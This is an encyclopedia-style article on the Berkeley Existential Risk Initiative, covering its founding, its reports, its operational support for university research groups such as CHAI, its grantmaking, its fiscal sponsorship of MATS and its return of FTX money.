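# The annual reports of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

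## What BERI is and what it has published about itself

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that hires staff, buys equipment and pays bills for researchers who work on existential risk, most of them at universities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or other permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Possible causes include asteroids, supervolcanoes, accidents in synthetic biology, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones, according to *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. BERI has published accounts of its work since its first year, though not for every year.

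Universities have their own staff for hiring, purchasing and expenses, but BERI says it can do these jobs for research groups faster and with fewer restrictions. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, a Forum post from inside BERI, lists ordinary tasks that are hard to do efficiently through university channels: hiring a graphic designer or copy editor, taking on a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a monthly software subscription, paying a contractor abroad, and buying from a supplier that the university does not support. The writer thought it unlikely that existential-risk researchers meet more red tape than other academics do because they keep trying odd projects that confuse the system. If that is right, the obstacles are common to universities generally, and a similar charity might be just as useful to academics in other fields.

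Even if the group got a more helpful administrator of its own, anyone on the university's payroll would still work under the university's rules and serve only that university. BERI's first funder said in 2017 that BERI, as a non-profit independent of any university, could help several organisations and move faster than a university allows.

### Founding, leadership and staff

Andrew Critch created BERI and was its first executive director. BERI incorporated in February 2017, according to Issa Rice's chronology on Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations for projects that bear on humanity's long-term future. Its payout record *March 2017* (2017) lists a single grant, of $14,838.02 to BERI on 21 March. Critch had asked for $50,000. The grant was all the money the fund held at the time, and the fund's manager found the remainder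 in the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor directs gifts to charities).

In July 2017, BERI received a grant that let it hire staff from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) gives the amount as $403,890, for core staff and for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI, BERI's first university partner, is a research centre at UC Berkeley that opened in August 2016 to work on making AI systems beneficial to humans. Open Philanthropy had already given CHAI $5.6 million at its launch, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Open Philanthropy said it funded BERI because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly. BERI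 had already done some web development and event coordination for CHAI, and Open Philanthropy expected it might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. BERI's staff reviewed the grant page before it was published, so the page is a sympathetic account of the problem rather than an independent measurement of it.

In its application, BERI (2017) requested $403,890, and "possibly" a further $245,810 to scale up. Nine years later, BERI still uses the mission statement from that application, to improve "human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing", almost word for word.

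In two posts on his personal blog in 2017, Critch developed the idea of "deserving trust", which he distinguished from having a good reputation. He used the idea that October in a BERI blog post about growth, ethics and oversight. Rice connects it with BERI's push toward transparency, and it is the closest thing to a stated motive for the reports that followed.

Sawyer Bernath has run BERI "since 2020", according to the EA Forum entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Bernath himself last edited in July 2022. The profile *Sawyer Bernath* from FAR.AI, a research organisation that has him on its board, lists him as BERI's executive director from 2019 to 2024. He joined the staff in 2019, so the earlier year may mark his arrival. The Forum entry also cites a February 2020 notice of board and staff changes, so 2020 is the better date for the handover.

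BERI has core staff, who run the organisation, and embedded staff, who are on its payroll but work inside a research group or project that BERI supports and have no part in running the charity. The number of full-time core employees rose from one to two during 2023, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* (BERI, 2024). The tax return for that year shows 30 employees, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on Cause IQ, a commercial database of charity filings, so nearly all of them were embedded. The people listed in the database include the director of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a senior policy analyst.

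The second core employee was Elizabeth Cooper, who became deputy director in the spring of 2023. She later succeeded Bernath, and by April 2026 BERI was naming her as executive director in its advertisements. Three people have led BERI in nine years, and for most of that time only one or two people have run it at a time.

### The reports, in order

BERI's accounts of its own work came out in several forms, with long gaps between some of them.

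| Publication | Date or years covered | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-annual report | August 2017 | PDF and blog post |
| Activity updates | October 2017 to March 2018 | Five blog posts, monthly except for the last |
| Annual reports | 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 | One for each year |
| *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* | January 2024 | Blog post |
| *Coming Up for Air* | 2026 | Blog post |

The first item is almost certainly BERI's only semi-annual report and dates from August 2017, although two later catalogues give the year as 2018. The Forum entry has August 2018, and an online bibliography lists the report as *Semi-annual report* (2018). But Rice retrieved it in February 2018, under the title "BERI's semi-annual report, August 2017". The bibliography's abstract, which a language model wrote, suggests that there was no second report a year later. It describes a very young organisation that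 was building up its internal operations, exploring donations of property, planning to offer personal assistants to researchers, and asking readers for tips about small initiatives to fund. It mentions neither BERI's first grants programme, announced on 25 September 2017, nor the more than a million dollars that BERI had given away by the following April.

BERI does not seem to have published a second half-yearly report. It switched to short activity updates on its blog. Timelines Wiki cites one for each month from October 2017 to January 2018 and a joint one for February and March 2018, by Rebecca Raible. The updates included minor details. The December update reported a donation of about $5 million from Jaan Tallinn, one of BERI's largest donors, and also that BERI had commissioned a tool to convert Google Docs files into a format for blogs. Rice's chronology stops in April 2018, so it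 doesn't show whether the updates continued after that.

In January 2026, BERI's *Transparency* page listed annual reports only for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023, with none for 2018 or 2019. Those were busy years. BERI opened a programme of grants to individuals in June 2018, which it announced on the Forum, and in August 2019 news appeared there that it was handing over the grantmaking it had done for Tallinn. Readers have to piece that period together from tax returns, blog posts and grant recipients' announcements. All four annual reports come from Bernath's time as director and describe BERI after it had turned mainly to helping university groups.

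BERI calls the annual reports "qualitative summaries of all of our activities". It publishes its detailed finances separately, in financial statements and its yearly public tax return (Form 990). The 2020 and 2021 reports also discussed future directions, and each ended with a list of predictions about BERI's activities in the year ahead. In January 2024 BERI moved the predictions to a separate blog post and added a list of goals, to make itself more accountable. That post mentions predictions only in the 2020 and 2021 reports, which suggests that the 2022 report had none.

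BERI's own managers write the reports. In *BERI is Hiring* (2024), Elizabeth Cooper reported that 8% of her working time over a year as deputy director went to external communications, which included the annual report, blog posts, Forum posts and website upkeep. She added that even a short blog post often went through three or four rounds of editing. Before she arrived, the core staff was a single person, so Bernath presumably wrote the reports for 2020 and 2021 himself. The author knew every hiring round and invoice at first hand, but managers who write the reports are also describing their own work, and they have to raise money for it.

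BERI probably never published an annual report for 2024. The January 2026 list has none for that year, although BERI had updated the donor list on the same page in July 2025. In April 2026, BERI described *Coming Up for Air* as its first blog post in nearly two years, and it would very likely have posted about an annual report if it had issued one in 2025. The evidence on a report for 2025 is thinner, because the year had barely ended when the January list was current. In April, BERI mentioned no such report and pointed readers to *Coming Up for Air* for an account of "where we've been, where we are, and where we're headed", which is much what an annual report would cover. The most likely reason for the apparent gap is workload, since the deputy who wrote the earlier reports had become the director and the number of groups that BERI supports had grown several times over.

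Besides the reports, BERI's transparency page has its articles of incorporation, its bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy, its code of conduct, and its original application for charitable status, with a warning that much of the application is out of date. A donor list names only those who have given explicit permission and combines the rest into a single total for each year. BERI has also published an anonymous survey from January 2022 in which its collaborators, the people it helps, describe the organization.

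BERI, by contrast, has used the EA Forum mostly to advertise. It posted a call for new collaborators every year from 2020 to 2023, and job notices for a software engineer, a research assistant and two deputy directors. Two brief posts from early 2024 cover its goals for that year and its return of money from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but both link to BERI's own site for details. The Forum's reference entry on BERI is no more independent. Bernath, under the name sawyer (2022), revised the entry's funding figures himself, and the entry refers readers back to the transparency page for detail about activities.

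### BERI in 2026

BERI launched a new website in the spring of 2026 and changed how it describes itself. On its earlier homepage, still up in February, BERI said its primary focus was collaborating with university research groups to help them do things "difficult or impossible through existing university administration channels". On the new one, it describes itself as a small, fully remote team that supports "research, policy work, and educational initiatives", with a current focus on existential risk and AI safety. It now presents university collaborations alongside fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. BERI also changed its slogan from catalysing "research" to catalysing "high-impact work".

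As BERI's scope has grown, so have its numbers, from 37 university groups in January 2024 to a reported total of more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries in April 2026. The later figure also includes fellowship programmes and policy projects, so university work alone has probably grown less. The headline figure on the new homepage is over 150 groups and projects supported since 2017, alongside more than $33 million in programme spending, but a paragraph further down the number supported is "over 115". The smaller number is most likely the count of active collaborations, but BERI does not explain the difference.

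The core team has not kept pace. In April 2026, BERI advertised for a deputy director who could run the organisation independently within one to two years, and it expected to hire several other staff over the next twelve months. In its April announcement, BERI estimated that the deputy's post combined what would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. About a tenth of the deputy's time is for external communications, and annual reports are listed first among those duties.

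## How BERI supports university research groups

BERI starts working with a new university group through a trial collaboration. If BERI wants to continue and can find the money, it converts the trial into a main collaboration, which is ongoing. BERI's services are free to the group during both.

### From application to main collaboration

BERI posted an open call on the EA Forum each year from 2020 to 2023, between late April and mid-July. University research groups and individual researchers could apply. In *BERI seeking new collaborators*, Bernath (posting as sawyer, 2020) invited people working on "long-termist projects", meaning projects intended to benefit humanity in the far future. By the fourth call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, which Elizabeth Cooper posted in July 2023, the condition was research that "aligns with BERI's mission".

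Neither condition is very specific, and BERI did not explain in the calls how it chooses among applicants. The best clue is in its 2017 funding proposal. At that time, BERI's executive director vetted every task for "impact and replaceability", roughly whether the task mattered and whether someone else could do it just as well. BERI also wrote that it would treat satisfied collaborators as a sign of success to the extent that it trusted its choice of them. If it still works that way, BERI mostly judges which research deserves help when it selects collaborators, and has less reason to second-guess their individual requests afterwards.

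A selected group can ask BERI to buy equipment, software and food, provide an Uber account for travel, and hire experts for research support. The list has barely changed over the years. In 2017, BERI hoped to offer "essentially any amenity that a company could provide to its staff", including office snacks and ergonomic desks.

BERI's first jobs for CHAI show where such help was useful. CHAI organised its first conference at short notice, and UC Berkeley's staff were unavailable for the setup, which fell outside working hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer to maintain a website that Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student, had built and run herself. Milli said he usually finished changes the same day and needed almost no oversight, so she could focus more on AI safety. BERI chose both examples for a grant application, so they are presumably among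 its better ones.

In 2017, before BERI had many groups to try out, it ran trials with contractors. It tested them on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them anything larger, and it budgeted for several trials per role because it expected some hires not to work out. BERI saw the freedom to do this as one of its advantages over university research groups.

Trials of whole groups seem to last longer. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project on the existential risks of AI that ran from 13 January to 17 December 2021. Those dates would fit a one-year trial that BERI did not convert, though Teesside does not call it a trial.

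By January 2022 BERI had converted two trials into main collaborations. One was with the Autonomous Learning Lab, a machine learning group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The other was with Sculpting Evolution, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab. BERI said it made both conversions with support from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to BERI for Sculpting Evolution, totalling $451,571 over two years.

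A good trial is probably not enough for a group to move up, because BERI also needs a funder willing to pay for that particular group. Sculpting Evolution's money came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. BERI had broadened its scope since 2017, when it supported only AI safety because that was the field its leaders knew.

### A computing cluster for CHAI

The largest single purchase BERI is known to have handled for a university group was a shared cluster of linked computers for CHAI's machine learning experiments. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to BERI for the project, apparently in February 2022. BERI was to use the money to set up the cluster in-house, buy computing resources, and hire a part-time system administrator.

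The sum was nearly three times BERI's first grant from Open Philanthropy. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given BERI more than $3.3 million in total, and about a third of that went to one cluster.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason on the grant page for sending the money through a small charity when UC Berkeley could buy computers itself. Its 2017 point about inflexible university spending probably still applied. The project also combined several jobs that BERI says are slow through university channels. Someone had to choose and order specialised hardware, possibly from a supplier the university did not already use, and find a part-time technician, which at a university means creating a position under its employment rules. BERI could do both under its own rules, and could try another technician if the first turned out badly.

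CHAI therefore gained mostly time and control, and Open Philanthropy published no estimate of either. The university might well have built a similar cluster eventually.

Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI to support interns at CHAI with stipends, software and computing. This meant paying junior researchers directly, which is a very different kind of support from lending out a web developer.

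### Researchers on BERI's payroll

BERI had planned from the beginning to employ technical staff for CHAI. It argued in 2017 that some useful tasks do little for a young academic's career, because academics advance by publishing. An engineer who hopes to work in industry, however, may be glad to have built a working product. BERI therefore wanted a machine learning engineer to prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published results in a form CHAI could use, and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. A Python developer, an illustrator, and a typesetter for researchers' papers were further down its list.

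In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire research engineers who would work only with CHAI. It said it had concluded from conversations with professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. In November 2019, it added $705,000 over two years, which covered one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI.

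The word "researchers" in the second grant marks a small but real change, because a researcher on BERI's payroll does part of the group's core work, whereas an engineer who tidies a code library provides a service to the group. Embedded researchers also make it harder to separate BERI's contribution from the group's own research, since their papers are in some sense the product of both.

BERI also works on AI standards, which set out how developers should assess and manage the risks of their systems. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 to BERI for work on developing and implementing such standards, with a separate grant to UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) for related work. That October, Tony Barrett advertised on the Forum for a research assistant in AI standards development. A second grant to BERI, which Open Philanthropy dates to February 2024, provided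 $713,000 for work on risk management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards. Open Philanthropy again funded CLTC alongside it.

CHAI had its own agenda, and BERI supplied people to help with it. In the standards grants, Open Philanthropy named the research as the purpose of BERI's money. BERI still employs and pays the staff, but over $1 million in two grants went to one line of policy research, so BERI's totals include more than equipment and travel.

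### From one group to many

BERI always intended to support other groups besides CHAI. In 2017 it was already discussing small projects with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk until it closed in 2024. But CHAI was the only group with a dedicated budget, and most of the grants in the first three years were for CHAI.

Around 2020, BERI sought to work with more university groups. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support, apparently that January, to help BERI "establish new collaborations". In May, Bernath's first open call offered free services to "a wider set" of university groups. Citing the pandemic, he also said BERI was ready to help people try new ways of getting things done.

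Each call also included a running total of BERI's support for university groups since 2017, which gives a rough measure of growth. The total was over $1 million in May 2020, over $2 million in April 2021, over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023. BERI thus took about three years to provide the first million and provided roughly five million more in the next three. Bernath listed Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge in 2020, and by 2022 the list also included Stanford and MIT.

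BERI's published counts of the groups themselves start later.

| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| 2026 | Over 115 | All research groups and projects supported to date, including fellowships and policy work |

The first three rows are close enough in meaning to compare. The number of groups grew by more than two and a half times in two years, with much of that growth in 2023, when BERI took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year. The last row is a running total from the current homepage, so it can't be compared with the others. It is also inexact, since BERI gives the total as over 105 in another version of the same paragraph.

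The open calls changed which groups got help. Before 2020, a group more or less had to know BERI already. CHAI had a close connection because Andrew Critch worked there as a researcher. An open call let a group at Teesside or Amherst apply without one.

### Who pays

In mid-2017 BERI had about $50,000, including a $5,000 loan due that year. Its first Open Philanthropy grant exactly matched two lines in its budget: $162,490 for running BERI for 18 months and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. BERI explained that it would be hard to promise good contractors work without at least a year's funding in hand.

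Since then, funders have mostly given BERI money for a named group. The clearest examples come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs a process for distributing money from Jaan Tallinn and other donors. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that SFF had given $799,000 to CHAI through the UC Berkeley Foundation and $247,000 to BERI for the BERI-CHAI collaboration. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) instead lists $779,000 for CHAI and describes BERI's $247,000 as general support, which BERI could have spent on any group. CHAI made its announcement on behalf of both organisations, so BERI probably did set the money aside for CHAI.

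In the next round, seven entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) list BERI as the receiving charity, for a total of $1,149,000. None of them is for BERI's own general support. SFF recommended $495,000 from two donors for the collaboration with FHI, $270,000 for AI governance work connected with FHI, $347,000 for BERI's collaboration with a Stanford group, and $37,000 for the collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It warned that some of these recommendations might never become grants.

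In the same round, CSER was to receive $145,000 through Cambridge's fundraising charity. Funders often give most of their support to the university and a smaller part to BERI for whatever the university handles badly. BERI's part was about a fifth of the total for CSER and about a quarter for CHAI. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025), a grant record from the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, describes a similar pair of grants, totaling $380,800, for a student fellowship on existential risk. The university got $244,728, which leaves $136,072 for BERI. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $59,400 for the InterACT Lab, a group that works on AI agents that cooperate with people, alongside a gift to UC Berkeley for the same work.

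The arrangement has continued. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the BERI-CLTC collaboration appears with $141,000.

Some of the sums are very small. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies how humans and AI systems interact. At $10,000 a year, that might cover some software and a few trips. The number of groups BERI supports is therefore a poor measure of how much help it gives, since this group counts the same as CHAI, which has a million-dollar cluster.

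A group on trial has usually not yet attracted a grant earmarked for it, so BERI presumably pays for the trial out of general funds, which are scarcer. Open Philanthropy addressed this problem by recommending $70,000 for the university collaboration programme itself, to increase the size of BERI's 2024 cohort. If $70,000 noticeably changes how many groups BERI can admit, trials must be cheap and money for them must be fairly tight.

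### The daily work

BERI's staff place these orders and run the hiring rounds. In October 2024 Elizabeth Cooper, then deputy director, published a breakdown of how she had spent her working time over the previous twelve months, based on the detailed time records that staff keep.

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Direct support of university collaborations | 35% |
| General management and administration | 23% |
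| Finance | 15% |
| External communications | 8% |
| Professional development | 5% |
| Everything else, including HR and fundraising | 14% |

BERI supported the groups directly through check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchasing. Much of its other work served them less directly. Its finance work, for example, included credit card approvals and preparing for the annual audit, and most of the transactions involved must have come from the groups' spending.

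The work is fragmented. Cooper logged 80 separate entries in two weeks, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. She estimated that about half of all work at BERI was unplanned, including new requests from collaborators. The free service to the groups more or less consists of having someone who will interrupt other work to handle tasks such as invoices.

The figures also show that the core team has little time for each group. If Cooper worked about 2,000 hours in the year, she spent 700 of them on direct support, or about 19 hours for each of the 37 groups that BERI had in January 2024. Bernath's time would add to that, and a group with embedded staff has other help. But a group that relies on the core team gets perhaps an hour or two of the deputy's time in a typical month, and BERI would lose half the team if either of the two core employees fell ill or left. When BERI surveyed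 its collaborators in January 2022, the core staff was a single person, and several collaborators praised their contact at BERI by name.

Cooper's post advertised for a new deputy, only BERI's second core hire in five years. She expected the deputy to spend much more time on general management for the first six months, because that category included most of the training. Replacing someone in a team of two is slow, and requests continue to arrive in the meantime.

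Eligibility is the other weak point. BERI's free services go to people in university groups it has accepted, so a researcher who leaves such a group can lose them. One respondent to the 2022 survey reported that after they left an eligible organisation, their work no longer qualified for BERI's operational support and had to move to another provider. They would have liked to stay with BERI, or at least to have had its help for longer. Researchers change jobs often, and some of the most promising projects start when they leave a university to set up on their own and have no administrators. BERI's fiscal sponsorship would probably cover a case like this today.

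## Grants, fiscal sponsorship and the return of FTX money

Apart from serving university groups, BERI has passed on other people's money in two ways. As a grant-maker, it chose who received a donation, and the recipient then spent it. As a fiscal sponsor, it holds money that a donor has given for a particular project and is responsible for how that project spends it. A grant-maker needs good judgement about which work deserves support, while a sponsor mostly needs reliable payroll, contracts and bookkeeping. BERI ran its main grant programmes from 2017 to 2019 and its largest known sponsorship after that.

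### Jaan Tallinn's money

BERI made its first two grants, of $100,000 each, in September 2017. One went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that researches the theory of AI alignment, and the other to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Three months later Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, roughly twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant that had paid for BERI's first staff. That month the Casey and Family Foundation and a donor who stayed anonymous also gave BERI $100,000 apiece, with no restrictions on its use. Its new money for grants was therefore about 25 times its new unrestricted funding.

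By March 2018 BERI had awarded at least $1,375,000 to four organisations, going by the grants that Timelines Wiki lists.

| Recipient | Total | Known purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $1,000,000 | $800,000 towards a venue, $100,000 for the website LessWrong 2.0 |
| MIRI | $200,000 | Half of it during MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
| FLI | $150,000 | Not stated |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $25,000 | A conference and a symposium on AI, ethics and society |

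CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, received nearly three-quarters of the money. Its $800,000 award was formally general support, but BERI intended it to help CFAR buy a permanent venue.

BERI had close ties to its largest grantee, CFAR. In April 2018 CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, for which BERI announced no specific activities. BERI was therefore giving a great deal to an organisation whose people it also worked with, though that doesn't make the venue a poor choice. In January 2018 BERI had incorporated a separate BERI Support Fund to add oversight of its grantmaking. Issa Rice wrote "how?" next to this in the chronology. BERI later discontinued the fund, the community initiative and the grants programme.

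BERI opened its grants to smaller applicants in 2018. Rebecca Raible announced the first round of "Project Grants" on the EA Forum in June, and BERI held a competition for individual grants that autumn with money from Jaan Tallinn. In December, Andrew Critch asked Forum readers for information about three organisations that might receive grants, work that programme officers would have done at a large foundation.

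### Handing over the grants

In August 2019 BERI announced that it planned to stop handling Tallinn's grants to other charities and that one or more separate teams would take over. Critch, who had been instrumental in making the grants, would oversee the change and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk in other ways.

The change applied only to grants to organisations. BERI kept the individual grants tied to its collaborations and left open whether it would ask Tallinn to fund another competition like the one in 2018. BERI gave no reason for the hand-off in the passage that readers shared on the Forum. It may have wanted to focus on universities, since it issued its first open call to research groups nine months later.

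SFF soon took over some of Tallinn's grants to organisations, which may explain the largest item in BERI's grant record. Impala's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile in a commercial database of funders, lists $2.5 million from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with no purpose given. SFF has used that foundation to pay its own grants, including one for $289,000 in July 2025 listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency*. BERI probably sent the $2.5 million there for SFF to distribute.

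BERI had once given away Tallinn's money, but it now sought his money from SFF, a fund that one of BERI's board members advised. When a reviewer of AI safety charities wrote that BERI's board advised SFF, someone from BERI replied that this was out of date. One of SFF's two advisers had left BERI's board that year, but the other, Critch, was still on it. The person who replied had stayed out of SFF's work because BERI received a lot of money through SFF and taking part would have been a major conflict of interest.

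Panels of outside evaluators recommend the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants, which limits any one adviser's influence. SFF says it had twelve evaluators in 2025, three of whom chose to remain anonymous.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

A new project often has a plan and a willing donor but isn't yet a legal entity, so it can't employ anyone or sign a lease. Many donors will also give only to a registered charity. Setting up a charity takes time, so the project may ask an existing one to act for it.

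Raft Foundation, a charity, offers two versions of fiscal sponsorship. In the comprehensive version, the project becomes one of the sponsor's own programmes. Its leaders keep considerable autonomy, but the sponsor legally employs the staff and is the party to every contract, so an unpaid supplier or a dismissed employee would sue the sponsor. In the other version, the project is a separate legal entity and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. The project then hires people and signs contracts in its own name, and generally has to count the grants as taxable income.

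A fiscal sponsor does not usually pay for a project's work. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, which has adopted fiscal sponsorship, says it still has to raise its own money from memberships, grants and donations. In a guide, the City of Chicago advises projects to approach a sponsor once they have a plan and realistic funding options, but before they ask for donations. Some projects use sponsorship as a step towards independence, while others stay with their sponsor for the long term.

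BERI lists the same services for sponsored projects as for university groups, including financial management, HR, grant administration and help with compliance. Unlike a university group, however, a project under comprehensive sponsorship has no legal entity other than BERI, so BERI is responsible for any mistakes in the project's payroll or taxes.

### From Stanford fellowships to MATS

BERI's largest known sponsorship grew out of its work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In March 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for stipends on SERI's summer research fellowship, which matches promising students with mentors, and in June 2022 it recommended another $400,000 for the fellowship. According to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, SFF's 2021 recommendation for BERI's Stanford collaboration was also for work with SERI, and Tallinn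 provided nearly all of the money, about $333,000.

MATS began under SERI's name in late 2021 as a two-month programme in which students researched AI alignment under a mentor. Open Philanthropy sent BERI money for it five times.

| Date | For | Amount to BERI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First programme | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | $2,047,268 |
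| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $428,942 |
| November 2023 | The programme generally | $2,641,368 |

These awards come to $6,320,705 in two years, more than ten times what Open Philanthropy gave BERI for the summer fellowships.

The table understates the cost of MATS because another non-profit, AI Safety Support, also received money for it. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* records $1,538,000 to that non-profit for the third cohort, so BERI received about 57% of Open Philanthropy's money for that cohort. The drop in June 2023 is also partly misleading, since Open Philanthropy made a separate grant to AI Safety Support for the fourth cohort.

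Open Philanthropy described the purpose of the first four awards as BERI's collaboration with SERI. For the fifth, it named AI Safety Support as the partner. By then, MATS had dropped Stanford's initials from its title and added AI governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to its subjects. The arrangement had begun as help for a university initiative and had become sponsorship of a training programme with its own staff.

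According to MATS, the sponsorship ended at the start of 2024, when MATS began operating as an independent charity. In a guide for projects leaving a sponsor, the Astera Institute suggests planning three to six months ahead and warns that unspent money does not always go with the project. A sponsor may be unwilling to transfer it through an "exit grant" if the new organization lacks charitable status or if the transfer would go against what donors intended.

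BERI passed on $1.95 million to MATS in five payments. It paid $1,000 on 29 January 2024, which looks like a test, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 each followed in May and June, and a last one of $450,000 in March 2025. Much of this money was probably what remained of the $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended in November 2023, just before MATS left.

Impala puts BERI's grants in 2024 at nearly $2.1 million, and the $1.5 million that MATS received that year would be most of it. BERI had given up its grants programme by then, although the AI-written summary in Impala's profile describes it as a foundation focused on invitation-only grantmaking. If the $1.5 million was left over from BERI's sponsorship of MATS, BERI was handing over funds that a donor had already given for MATS, not choosing MATS from a field of candidates in 2024.

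In 2025 MATS, which BERI used to sponsor, received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. That is more than half of what BERI has spent on all its programmes since 2017.

BERI's current sponsored projects are harder to identify because its 2026 homepage does not list them separately from its university groups. The awards to BERI that funders announced in 2025 were for work attached to universities. BERI's part in the University of Chicago's student fellowship, for example, resembles its early work for SERI, but the fellowship is not a sponsored project in the strict sense because a university backs it.

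The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the organisation it wants to support and the "receiving charity" in separate columns. In 2026, for example, it lists the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk as the receiving charity for a network of researchers in agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. Such an entry shows who will hold the money, but not who employs the staff or whether the project is a separate legal entity.

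### Why a charity may have to repay a bankrupt donor

FTX, the company Sam Bankman-Fried founded, launched a grant-making arm called the Future Fund in February 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, and the fund's team announced their resignation the same day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

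When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate collects what is left for its creditors. It can also try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* mentions a window of 90 days before the filing, but that window applies to payments that favoured one creditor over the others. Donations are more exposed to the federal rule on fraudulent transfers, which covers transfers made up to two years before the filing and therefore everything the Future Fund gave.

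Under that rule, the estate can win by showing either that the payer meant to cheat its creditors, or that the payer got less than reasonably equivalent value in return and was insolvent at the time or in one of a few similar conditions. The second route puts charities at risk because a donor gets nothing of equal value for a gift. The dispute is then mainly about the donor's finances, and a charity that took the money in good faith may still have to give it back.

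A fiscal sponsor's projects are legally part of one entity, so a claim over one project's grant can fall on funds meant for another. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that host several projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* quotes the head of the American charity as saying that the money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use of their gifts. Without those donors, Effective Ventures might have had to use funds meant for other projects.

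In early February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month. Some grantees were trying to repay before anyone ordered them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. Its lawyers concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of pursuing, although some people with grants under $50,000 had received demands.

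### BERI's settlement

BERI had received $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on BERI. That was less than 1% of the roughly $17 million it had received from all donors. On 12 February 2024, Elizabeth Cooper announced on the Forum that BERI had returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. She didn't give the amount in the post, but it was probably $100,000, unless BERI received more FTX money between July 2022 and FTX's collapse that November.

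Cooper said she was posting because many Forum readers had also received FTX money and might face claims of their own. She did not say in the notice why BERI paid. The word "settlement" suggests that BERI acted at least partly under legal pressure, and not purely from conscience. A charity in its position also had a practical reason to settle, since a lawyer's fees could soon use up much of $100,000.

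Forum users had argued since the collapse about whether grantees ought to return money even if nobody could force them to. Some argued for returning it because FTX owed its profits to its depositors from the moment it began misusing their money, whether or not the depositors knew about their losses. One commenter would have wanted BERI to repay immoral gains even if it had to cancel projects. There was also an argument that charities differed from people who had done paid work for FTX, because a worker who gives back wages has also lost the labour, while a charity gave the donor nothing in exchange.

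Others pointed out that some of FTX's profits were presumably earned honestly and that a grantee could not tell which dollars it had received. They also worried that money returned to the FTX Foundation, whose leadership had resigned, might never reach the customers. Paying the bankruptcy estate largely addresses that worry, because the estate exists to pay the people FTX owed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems, found the choice fairly easy. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that it had not spent most of its grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC thought the moral question was more complex for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. It set its grant aside and said it might reconsider if FTX's customers were unexpectedly repaid in full.

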